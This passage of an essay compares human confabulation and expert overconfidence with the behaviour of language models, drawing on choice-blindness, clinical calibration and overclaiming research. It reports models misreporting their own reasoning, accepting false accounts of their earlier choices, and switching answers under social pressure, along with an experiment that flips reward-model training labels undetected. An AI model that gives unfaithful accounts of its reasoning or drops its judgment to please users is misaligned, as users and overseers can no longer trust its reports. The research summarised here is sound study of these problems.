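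Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere works as an "interpreter", making up explanations for whatever the person does. The incentive theory doesn't explain this case well, since the patient would have lost very little by saying "I don't know". But few people have had this operation, and Marcus could fairly exempt them, as he exempted people with schizophrenia.

### John Dean and the tapes

John Dean, whom Hinton cites as an example of reconstruction, was healthy and had good reason to be careful. In June 1973 Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings concerning Watergate, the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices that the White House had tried to cover up. His opening statement ran to 245 pages, and some writers called him "the human tape recorder". It then emerged that Nixon's office had been fitted with a tape recorder, which was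 running at the time. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared the testimony with the transcripts of two of the meetings.

The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, just after a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, one of them Gordon Liddy. In his testimony, Dean got the gist of this meeting wrong as well as the words. He said that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, praising his work and saying he was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean also recalled warning that the cover-up might one day unravel. According to the transcript, Nixon said none of these things at the start of the meeting. Dean gave no such warning and told Nixon that nothing was going to "come crashing down". Nixon did compliment him later in the conversation, for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean didn't mention that remark when he testified.

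Dean did much better on the meeting of 21 March 1973, at which he warned Nixon of a "cancer" close to the presidency. His account of the first hour was right in gist, but he had spent most of that hour delivering a report he had prepared in advance, and he probably went over it again afterwards. He barely mentioned the remaining 45 minutes, after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had joined them. During the meeting Nixon said several times that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered this but misdated it to 13 March. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it, but the transcript for 13 March contains no such remark.

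Dean was still right about the most important facts. There was a cover-up, the people he named took part in it, and Nixon knew about it and was willing to pay. Neisser proposed the word "repisodic" for memories like these, which feel like a single episode but stand for something that happened repeatedly.

Neisser thinks Dean was probably not lying in most of the errors, because the real conversations were as incriminating as the ones Dean described. The supposed warning to Nixon is more suspect, since it made Dean look wiser than he had been.

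Dean's testimony counts against Marcus's claim that people rarely make things up wholesale, because Dean described whole exchanges that never took place. But his inventions fitted the real situation closely, unlike ChatGPT's false claim that Marcus had a pet chicken. Neisser also guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would because he was ambitious and self-centred, and said that a single case could not show how typical Dean was.

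Under questioning, Dean did admit some uncertainty. When Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had said that no one in the White House had been indicted, Dean answered that he couldn't recall. But when Baker kept pressing for exact words, Dean supplied some and agreed that his version of Nixon's praise was "close to the exact language". He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspects that the cross-examination made Dean more credible overall. Asking a witness for more detail can therefore produce more confabulation as well as admissions of doubt.

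### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Experiments on ordinary people have mostly dealt with invented reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none gave its position as a reason; they cited differences in quality that did not exist.

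Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by offering a plausible theory of why someone would choose as they did, rather than by observing their own thinking. If so, a stranger who hears a description of the situation should be able to guess the reasons about as well as the person who made the choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) report in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that researchers tried this comparison in various forms but never settled the issue. One difficulty was that nobody knew what a genuine report of one's reasons would look like. Another was that the stocking experiment showed that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which individuals it had influenced.

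In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one. Participants objected at once to 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting every later sign that they had noticed, they detected at most 26%. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

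The researchers called this choice blindness. Some participants must have invented reasons, because they cited features that only the rejected face had. Others unknowingly described their original choice, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

Raters scored the explanations for certainty, detail and emotion without knowing which photographs the experimenter had swapped. Explanations of swapped and genuine choices scored the same on all three. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations. Even if nobody had done so after a genuine choice, using this self-questioning to detect swaps would have given an AUC of only 0.525, where 0.5 is chance.

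Raters can miss subtle differences, so in their 2006 paper Johansson and colleagues used word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning to analyze explanations from another 80 people. In one condition, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions to keep people talking for up to a minute, which increased the average length of an explanation from 20 words to 97. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared 163 explanations of undetected swaps with 228 explanations of genuine choices and found very few differences.

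Choice blindness also occurs with tastes, smells and financial decisions. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, offered people two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers before asking them to taste or smell their favourite again. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people of mixed age and education made hypothetical pension choices and detected at most 37.2% of the swaps.

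By the test of error cues, these human errors come with almost no warning, because *s* and *f* are nearly equal. Schneier and Sanders's example of people who admit they can't do calculus does not apply to questions about one's own reasons, because everyone feels like an authority on those.

### Noticing the swap and saying nothing

A person who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by asking 41 people to choose between photographs on a screen while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Each person saw eight swaps, and participants mentioned 56.4% of them at once. After the researchers explained the trick, participants went back through the trials and picked out those they thought were swapped, which raised the total to 92.1%. They rarely picked a trial without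 a swap, so they were not simply guessing. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention.

Ten of the 41 never objected during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway. People who give reasons for a choice they know they did not make are bluffing rather than confabulating.

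Social pressure probably explains some of this silence. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Participants who trust the experimenter may assume they pressed the wrong key themselves.

But the objection does not explain everything. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces with another 23 people, participants reported only 71.7% of the swaps, either immediately or later. They also had more chances to become suspicious, because each saw eight swaps rather than the three in the original experiment. After the original experiment, Johansson and Hall's team described a study with secretly swapped faces to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% said they would have spotted the swaps. People who had seen the trick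 and kept quiet would have had little reason to say this and then act surprised when they learned the truth.

Choice blindness therefore seems to be a mixture of confabulation and polite bluffing, in proportions that depend on the experiment's set-up. The difference matters more for theories of how the errors arise than for someone listening to the explanations, who in either case gets hardly any warning that they are made up.

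### Swapped preferences in people and models

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is unusual in applying this method to both people and language models. The task was to compare two chatbot replies and pick the better one, as annotators do for RLHF.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each judged 20 pairs of replies and had to justify some of the choices on a separate page that showed only the selected reply. For four pairs, the page instead showed the rejected reply, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 mentioned none. When they didn't object, their justifications for the swapped replies were similar in length and timing to those for replies they had actually chosen.

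In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that explained the connection with Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure overstates how often people confabulated. Wu sorted the justifications by their content:

| What the justification contained | Swaps | Share |
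|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was the wrong reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

People in the second row gave reasons that fitted their real choice, perhaps because they hadn't read the new page closely. Only the reasons in the third row are clearly confabulation. General praise could apply to either reply, so the true rate of confabulation could be anywhere from 21% to about 57% of swaps. Nine participants who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed more than they said. Language models did the initial sorting, and Wu acknowledges that human raters should check a sample.

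Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to fifteen models from eight providers. Each model picked one reply from each pair and explained why. Wu then told it that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive". After being told that it had chosen A, it praised the same reply for being focused and clear.

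In another condition, the models gave only a letter for their first choice, with no reasons. Acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still rejected the false account almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had caught the error by matching it against their own earlier text, while others went back to the original replies. The results fit this reading but do not establish it, because Wu did not look inside the models. The letter was still in the conversation, so a model that accepted the false account had a record of its real choice and did not use it.

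The gap between 91% for people and 1.5% for most models does not show that people are far worse, because the procedures differed in ways that favoured the models. A model could see the whole exchange, including both replies and its own answer. The participants saw one reply, with no letter to identify it, and had to remember the other. They had also written no reasons before the swap, so the letter-only condition is the closer match. A fairer experiment would give people a transcript of their choice. Removing the models' first answer instead would put them at too great a disadvantage, because a model that starts a new conversation has no way to remember its choice.

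The false account was also easier for models to contradict, because they read a sentence stating the wrong letter, whereas human participants saw the wrong text. The models included small and older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the strongest systems of late 2026.

Social pressure had a much larger effect on the models than the false account did. When Wu described their choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. A model can evidently give up its earlier choice even when that choice is available to it. Similarly, some participants in the pupil experiment saw the swap and went along with it, but they said nothing, whereas the models openly switched choices.

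In a third experiment, Wu deliberately reversed some of the preferences used to train reward models, the programs that score replies during RLHF. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies in one reward model. In a larger one, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual check, hardly changed, falling by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller reward model when a tenth of the labels were reversed. Unreliable human preferences could therefore affect a model's training without anyone noticing. But annotators do not normally have their choices swapped, so the experiment does not show how many real labels are wrong.

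### Whether models describe their own reasoning correctly

Researchers can partly trace a language model's computation and compare it with the model's own explanation, whereas they can only infer a person's reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

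The model got the sum right but explained its method incorrectly. Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human explanations fits this case well, because the model gave the standard account of how people add, which would have appeared many times in its training text. An adult who adds two numbers at a glance might well describe the school method too.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that an answer's position can influence a model's choice without appearing among its stated reasons, much as in the stockings experiment. They gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and their arguments for it almost never mentioned the pattern.

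Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced their answers in their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Nobody has run the same test on people, so we can't tell from these figures whether models or people explain themselves more honestly.

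Some experiments suggest that models have some limited access to their own workings. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted itself better than a second model did, even though the second had trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed the same comparison between chooser and stranger for people, and in this experiment the chooser did better. The advantage appeared on simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones.

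In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested introspection more directly by adding the internal pattern for a concept to a model's processing and asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, a figure that Wu also cites as evidence of weak self-monitoring. The models rarely reported a thought when Lindsey had added nothing, so a report was evidence that a concept had been added, but the lack of one didn't show that nothing had been.

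Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier processing, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using some internal trace of what it had been about to write. Wu's explanation for some of the models, that they match against earlier text, cannot account for that result.

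### The missing tests on professionals

The people in these experiments were patients, shoppers, volunteers and online annotators. Most had little at stake, and none was explaining a professional decision. There appears to be no published choice-blindness test in which doctors, lawyers or other specialists had to justify swapped decisions in their own field.

Expertise could make people either more or less likely to notice that their choice has been swapped. In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people were more likely to mention a swap the surer they had been of their choice, so a specialist with firm reasons for a diagnosis might object more readily than someone comparing two pleasant photographs. But specialists also know many plausible reasons for the option they rejected, which would make a false explanation easier to produce and harder for others to recognise. Expertise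 gives little protection against a related lapse, inattentional blindness, in which people overlook an object in plain view because they are attending to something else. Across a small number of pooled studies, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the object.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could ask doctors to choose between two treatment plans for each of a series of fictional patients, then return some of the rejected plans as if the doctors had chosen them and ask for a justification. Colleagues who did not know about the swaps could then try to tell the invented justifications from the real ones. Models could take the same test, provided that either both groups or neither had a record of their first answer.

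## Measured overconfidence among doctors, forecasters and other specialists

Researchers have often measured doctors' confidence by asking them to read a vignette (a written description of a patient), name the illness and rate how sure they are. The ratings show whether doctors can tell their good diagnoses from their bad ones when asked, though patients seldom ask doctors how sure they are.

### Doctors on easy and hard cases

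In the best-known of these studies, Meyer and colleagues (2013) recruited 118 American general internists online and gave each of them four case vignettes, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four steps: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive tests. After each step, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

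Doctors who were more confident also asked for fewer extra tests. On the harder cases they asked for more reference materials, but they mostly did not seek more tests or second opinions, according to *Bold and Wrong*, a summary from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals.

A rating from 0 to 10 is not a probability, so without knowing what the doctors meant by their ratings, we can't read 6.4 out of 10 as 64%, subtract 5.8% and report 58 points of overconfidence. One doctor may give a 6 to a diagnosis they would bet on at even odds, while another may give a 6 to an unlikely diagnosis because it is the best candidate on the list.

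The comparison between easier and harder cases does not depend on that conversion, since the same doctors used the same scale for both. For the ratings to have tracked accuracy, a difference of less than one point out of ten would have to represent a drop from 55% to 6% in the probability of being right. More likely, the doctors barely noticed how much harder the second pair of cases was.

Researchers can make a vignette hard by giving the patient symptoms that suggest a more common illness than the real one. A doctor with sound general knowledge will then be confident and wrong. TruthfulQA tests language models with similarly misleading questions. Results from such questions exaggerate how often confident answers are wrong in ordinary use. Meyer and colleagues also used only two hard cases.

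Charles Friedman and colleagues (2005) got a milder result, described in Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005). They gave difficult cases to senior medical students, third-year residents (doctors in specialist training) and experienced faculty internists. To measure confidence, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 4 whether they would want further help. They called a diagnosis "aligned" if the participant correctly judged whether it was right or wrong.

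Faculty diagnosed 50% of the cases correctly and residents 44%, but their confidence matched their correctness about equally often, in 64% and 63% of cases. Students scored highest on this measure, at 78%, because the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. Someone who gets three-quarters of the cases wrong and asks for help every time would score 75% without being able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

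The published percentages allow a better measure. The faculty's 36% of misaligned diagnoses consisted of wrong ones that they trusted (13% of all cases) and right ones that they doubted (23%). Since they were wrong half the time, they must have wanted help on about 75% of their wrong diagnoses and 46% of their right ones. These rates are *s* and *f*, and they give an AUC of about 0.64. The same calculation gives about 0.62 for residents. The doctors' doubts therefore carried some information, but they doubted right answers more often than they trusted wrong ones. How much of this counts as underconfidence depends on where the researchers drew the line between wanting help and not wanting it.

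### Recent studies of residents, dentists and dermatologists

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) asked 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States to diagnose eight written cases. The residents were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. They also reached the correct ones faster, taking 115 seconds on average compared with 129. A slow answer was therefore a weak sign of error, which a colleague in the room might notice.

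Yet the same study describes the residents as poorly calibrated. The researchers plotted each resident's average confidence against their average accuracy and found almost no relationship, with an *R*² of 0.03. Both results can hold because each resident was more confident than usual when right, but the more confident residents were not more accurate than the others. A patient might therefore learn over the years to notice when their own doctor is less sure than normal, but would gain very little by picking the more confident of two unfamiliar doctors.

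The residents' wish for help was also a poor guide to whether their diagnoses were right. They wanted to consult extra resources for 68% of their wrong diagnoses and 59% of their right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much larger in Friedman's study.

*Periodontal precision* found a stronger link between average confidence and average accuracy among dentists classifying gum disease. The correlation was 0.37 for gum specialists, 0.28 for general dentists and 0.16 for dental students. The residents' *R*² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so they resembled the students more than the specialists.

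In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave 71 dentists and 181 students seven cases, each with a photograph and five possible diagnoses. Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. Each extra point on a ten-point confidence scale was associated with 1.265 times the odds of a correct answer, so a four-point increase would correspond to a rise from a 50% chance of being right to about 72%.

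Participants' confidence did not match their accuracy on one case, a patient with one side of the face paralysed. Only 34.9% got it right, but their average confidence was 6.33, close to the 6.66 they gave to a mouth cancer that 62.7% recognised. Some participants identified the paralysis but chose the wrong side. The healthy muscles pull the mouth towards the healthy side, which can make that side look like the damaged one. This visual cue resembles the misleading associations that Cheang and colleagues describe in language models.

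Dermatologists must decide whether a dark patch on the face is harmless or an early melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, collected 2,445 judgements of magnified photographs from 105 dermatologists and 52 trainees. When separating melanomas from everything else, participants were right 78.1% of the time when confident, 65.9% when uncertain and 61.4% when not confident.

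Calculated from the numbers in each group, the AUC is 0.59. Participants gave confident ratings to 39% of their wrong judgements and 56% of their right ones. When they had to name which of six types of patch they were seeing, the AUC was only 0.55. Sadi and colleagues' models had almost the same AUC, but it was for unprompted wording on quite different questions, so the two figures are not comparable.

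Comparing the least and most experienced participants shows why "overconfident" is too crude a description. The table gives their results on melanomas against everything else, and "unsure" covers the two lower confidence levels.

| Years of practice with a dermatoscope | Right | Confident | Wrong when confident | Wrong when unsure | Share of errors made confidently | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
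| Under 1 | 71% | 28% | 24% | 31% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Over 8 | 71% | 65% | 21% | 43% | 47% | 0.62 |

The two groups were equally accurate, but the experienced group felt confident more than twice as often. When its members felt unsure, they were more likely to be wrong than unsure beginners were. But they felt unsure so rarely that they were confident in almost half of their errors, twice the beginners' share. A reviewer who checked only the unsure judgements would therefore find a smaller share of the experienced group's errors, but would have fewer judgements to check.

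Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people make. Participants recommended watching and waiting for 32.4% of the melanomas they judged confidently, but for only 14.3% of those they judged without confidence. Doubt led them to order a biopsy or a closer scan. Participants with five to eight years' experience caught only 31.2% of melanomas when they were confident, compared with 51.9% when they weren't, though the second figure is based on few cases. In this task, confident participants often seem to have been sure that the patch was harmless, which is usually true but occasionally a disastrous mistake.

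### What vignettes leave out

Doctors are far more accurate in ordinary practice than the 5.8% measured on difficult vignettes. *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, a review critical of doctors' self-assessment, states that the great majority of diagnoses are correct. Studies that use difficult vignettes therefore measure doctors' confidence on hard cases, but provide very little evidence of how many confident errors a patient should expect.

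In practice, doctors can order a test, ask a colleague or wait. Friedman's cases often omitted the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. Meyer and colleagues asked the doctors which resources they would want, but those who wanted a second opinion did not get one. The dermatologists judged photographs without the patient's history and could not touch the skin or see it in natural light. In interviews for *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians*, one hospital doctor said it might take until the second or third day to understand a case. A vignette study would count that doctor's first impression as an error.

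Doctors can also act sensibly without being sure of the diagnosis. One emergency doctor interviewed in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often treat patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". Such treatment protects the patient even if the recorded diagnosis is wrong, but studies that score only the diagnosis don't measure this.

Looking things up does not always prevent diagnostic errors. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians worked through eight difficult cases with access to textbooks, articles and web searches. In 28% of attempts, they listed neither the correct diagnosis nor its category. Specialised software reduced this to 15%, so the clinicians had not got everything they needed from those sources.

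Extra information can make confidence less reliable. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a classic experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians a single patient's case in stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage while their accuracy improved only modestly, so they became more overconfident as they learned more. Doctors in a real hospital get far more information than a vignette contains, and some of it may have the same effect.

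None of these studies recorded what the doctors would have told a patient. Doctors may express more confidence when reassuring an anxious patient than when giving a researcher a rating.

### Political experts, weather forecasters and feedback

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem with doctors' ratings by asking for something closer to a probability. For almost 20 years, he collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Collins explains the method in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts divided 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, so giving 7 points to an outcome meant a 70% chance.

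The experts did badly even when they were most certain. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. Neither years of experience nor access to classified information made any difference. Many experts explained their worst misses by saying they had almost been right and that one small change would have made their forecasts correct.

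The experts' forecasts were informative, although these figures are often cited as proof that experts know nothing. Events an expert called certain happened up to 75% of the time, and events an expert called impossible happened 15% of the time. A listener who took "certain" to mean "probable" and "impossible" to mean "unlikely" would have learned a good deal, although some of that knowledge may have been as simple as expecting things to stay the same. Of the three imaginary advisers, Tetlock's experts resemble C, who was overconfident but still useful. *Long range subjective probability*, a later study that uses Tetlock's data, says that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done.

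Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied forecasters at the US National Weather Service and found that their probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. When they forecast a 70% chance, it rained about 70% of the time. Like Tetlock's experts, they were predicting an uncertain future, so expertise does not always lead to overconfidence.

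The standard explanation is feedback, and the amount matters because chance can hide overconfidence in a small sample. Suppose a forecaster who says "80%" is right only 70% of the time. After *n* such forecasts, the observed success rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). The 10-point gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when *n* is 84. A weather forecaster who says "80%" twice a week reaches this number in ten months. A doctor who learns the outcome of one diagnosis in ten needs to make 840 diagnoses at 80% confidence. Tetlock's experts made forecasts that took up to five years to resolve, and each one concerned a different event.

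Doctors' own accounts support the point about missing outcomes. The hospital doctors in *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* mainly checked whether they had been right by going back to patients' records, which often gave no clear answer. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, add that clinicians often assume a diagnosis was right when they hear nothing more about it, and so count unreported misses as successes.

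Researchers tested feedback on Dutch medical students about to start clinical internships. Each student diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options. One group received no feedback, a second learned whether each answer was right, and a third also received an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without help. In all, 116 students finished the study.

| Feedback | Accuracy | Confidence (0–10) | *R*² |
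|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.74 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.38 | 0.12 |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 68% | 6.39 | 0.19 |

Feedback improved both calibration and accuracy, and Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Students who received feedback became slightly more confident, and their accuracy rose enough to match their confidence. On the difficult X-rays, where low confidence would be most useful as a warning, feedback did not improve calibration. The test included only two of these X-rays, and the whole experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show what years of prompt feedback would do.

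Weather forecasters also answered nearly the same question every day, started from computer models and had to publish a number rather than a vague "probably". Any of these advantages could account for some of their good calibration. Still, across occupations, specialists fairly consistently seem to know their limits best when they make the same kind of judgement many times and soon see the result. Political analysts rarely have these conditions, many doctors have them only for some of their patients, and a forensic examiner who wrongly declares two fingerprints a match may never learn of the error.

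### Experts' confidence in their wrong answers

People can become less overconfident without getting better at spotting their own errors. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded their confidence in each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs, and sometimes more confident. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* explains that the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right.

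An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a layperson gets 50% of the answers right and is 72% confident when right and 68% when wrong. Their average confidence is 70%, so they are overconfident by 20 points. An expert gets 80% right and is 90% confident when right and 75% when wrong. The expert's average confidence is 87%, which is 7 points too high. The expert is much better calibrated by the usual measure, but a client would hear the expert's wrong answers stated with more confidence than the layperson's.

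In this example, the expert's confidence also differs more between right and wrong answers, which would help a client who heard many answers. But Han and Dunning found that resolution, which is how much accuracy varies between levels of confidence, was low for experts and non-experts alike. The experts' extra confidence was mostly justified by their extra knowledge, but it did not help much to identify their wrong answers.

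Specialists make fewer errors in their own field than other people do, but a larger share of their errors may sound certain. People who consult them may therefore get less warning when an answer is wrong.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Overclaiming means claiming to know things that do not exist. Quizzes and vignettes have right answers that an expert might know, but no amount of knowledge could justify an overclaim. People like to test chatbots in a similar way. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the psychologist David Dunning described asking the University of Michigan's version of ChatGPT what people mean by "You should try to eat the taco upside down," a phrase he had just made up. The chatbot called it a playful suggestion and then a metaphor for seeing familiar things in a new way.

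In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) tested whether people claim to know about things that don't exist. In one study, 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented. Participants who rated their knowledge of finance higher claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even when the researchers controlled for their actual financial knowledge. The same pattern appeared in biology, philosophy, literature and geography.

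Some of these people may have been bluffing to look clever. To check, the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms in a list were fictitious, so claiming to know them all would risk embarrassment. Fradera (2015) reports in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* that participants became more willing to say they had never heard of a term, but those who rated themselves highly still overclaimed more than the rest, by about the same margin as before. The remaining false claims look more like sincere mistakes, though the ones that disappeared may have been bluffs or guesses about vaguely familiar words.

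A further experiment tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming. Participants took an easy geography quiz, a very hard one or none, then rated their familiarity with a list of American places. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* reports that those who had taken the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography and were more likely to claim knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

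The study mostly concerned people who think they are experts, though Fradera's headline simply calls them experts. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) separated real expertise from self-perceived expertise. The researchers pooled 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that varied how much people knew. The more people really knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. The researchers call this protection modest, and it was greatest for people who also thought highly of their own knowledge.

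Perceived expertise therefore encourages false claims of knowledge while real expertise discourages them, and most specialists have both. A cardiologist who hears of an invented heart condition has reason to think "I would know about that", which encourages a false claim, but also knows the real conditions well enough to notice that this one is not among them. People who knew more made these judgements more automatically. People who knew less tended to deliberate, and Atir and colleagues suggest that they may have convinced themselves that the term was familiar. Advice to stop and think could therefore backfire for people who know little about the subject.

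Overclaiming is related to overconfidence but may not be the same thing. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found a medium-sized correlation between the two and suggested that a feeling of knowing could produce both. Ticking "familiar" beside an invented term is also a smaller step than explaining what the term means, as the chatbot did with the taco. The studies show that people will claim to know invented terms, but do not show whether they would go on to supply details.

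People who have just learned the basics may be most at risk of overconfidence. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) compared students in introductory classes with students in unrelated classes. After a finance class, students claimed more familiarity with invented financial terms and were more confident that they could answer questions about them even when the researchers gave them an incentive to be accurate. A psychology and law class had the same effect, and Dunning said in a talk that 83% of its students claimed some knowledge of legal concepts the researchers had made up. Two years later, the students were still overclaiming more than the comparison class.

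Atir and Dunning also randomly assigned participants to a short training course on GPS or another topic, to rule out differences between the people who choose each class. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms and felt more confident about real material the course hadn't covered. The training had made them feel more expert and had given them a basic outline of the subject, which was enough to think of a plausible meaning for a term they had never seen.

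## Studies that put the same questions to people and models

A few research teams have given people and language models the same questions and asked both how sure they were. This avoids the main problem with comparing a doctor's confidence about a case vignette with a chatbot's confidence about a trivia answer, which is that the questions differ. However, most teams recruited members of the public instead of specialists, and most tested models that are now out of date.

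### Yes-or-no questions that models were unlikely to have seen

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, wrote a program to generate questions that a model would have to reason about. The program applied simple logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, for instance by negating a fact or linking two facts in a chain. The researchers put 10,000 of these questions to five models and asked for the probability that each answer was right. People recruited through Prolific each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000 and gave the same kind of estimate.

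| | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Right when fully sure | Fall in accuracy per 10-point fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 | 81% | about 5 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 86% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 | 80% | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 | 83% | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 | 43% | 14 |

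The models' figures in the last two columns come from straight lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to the answers.

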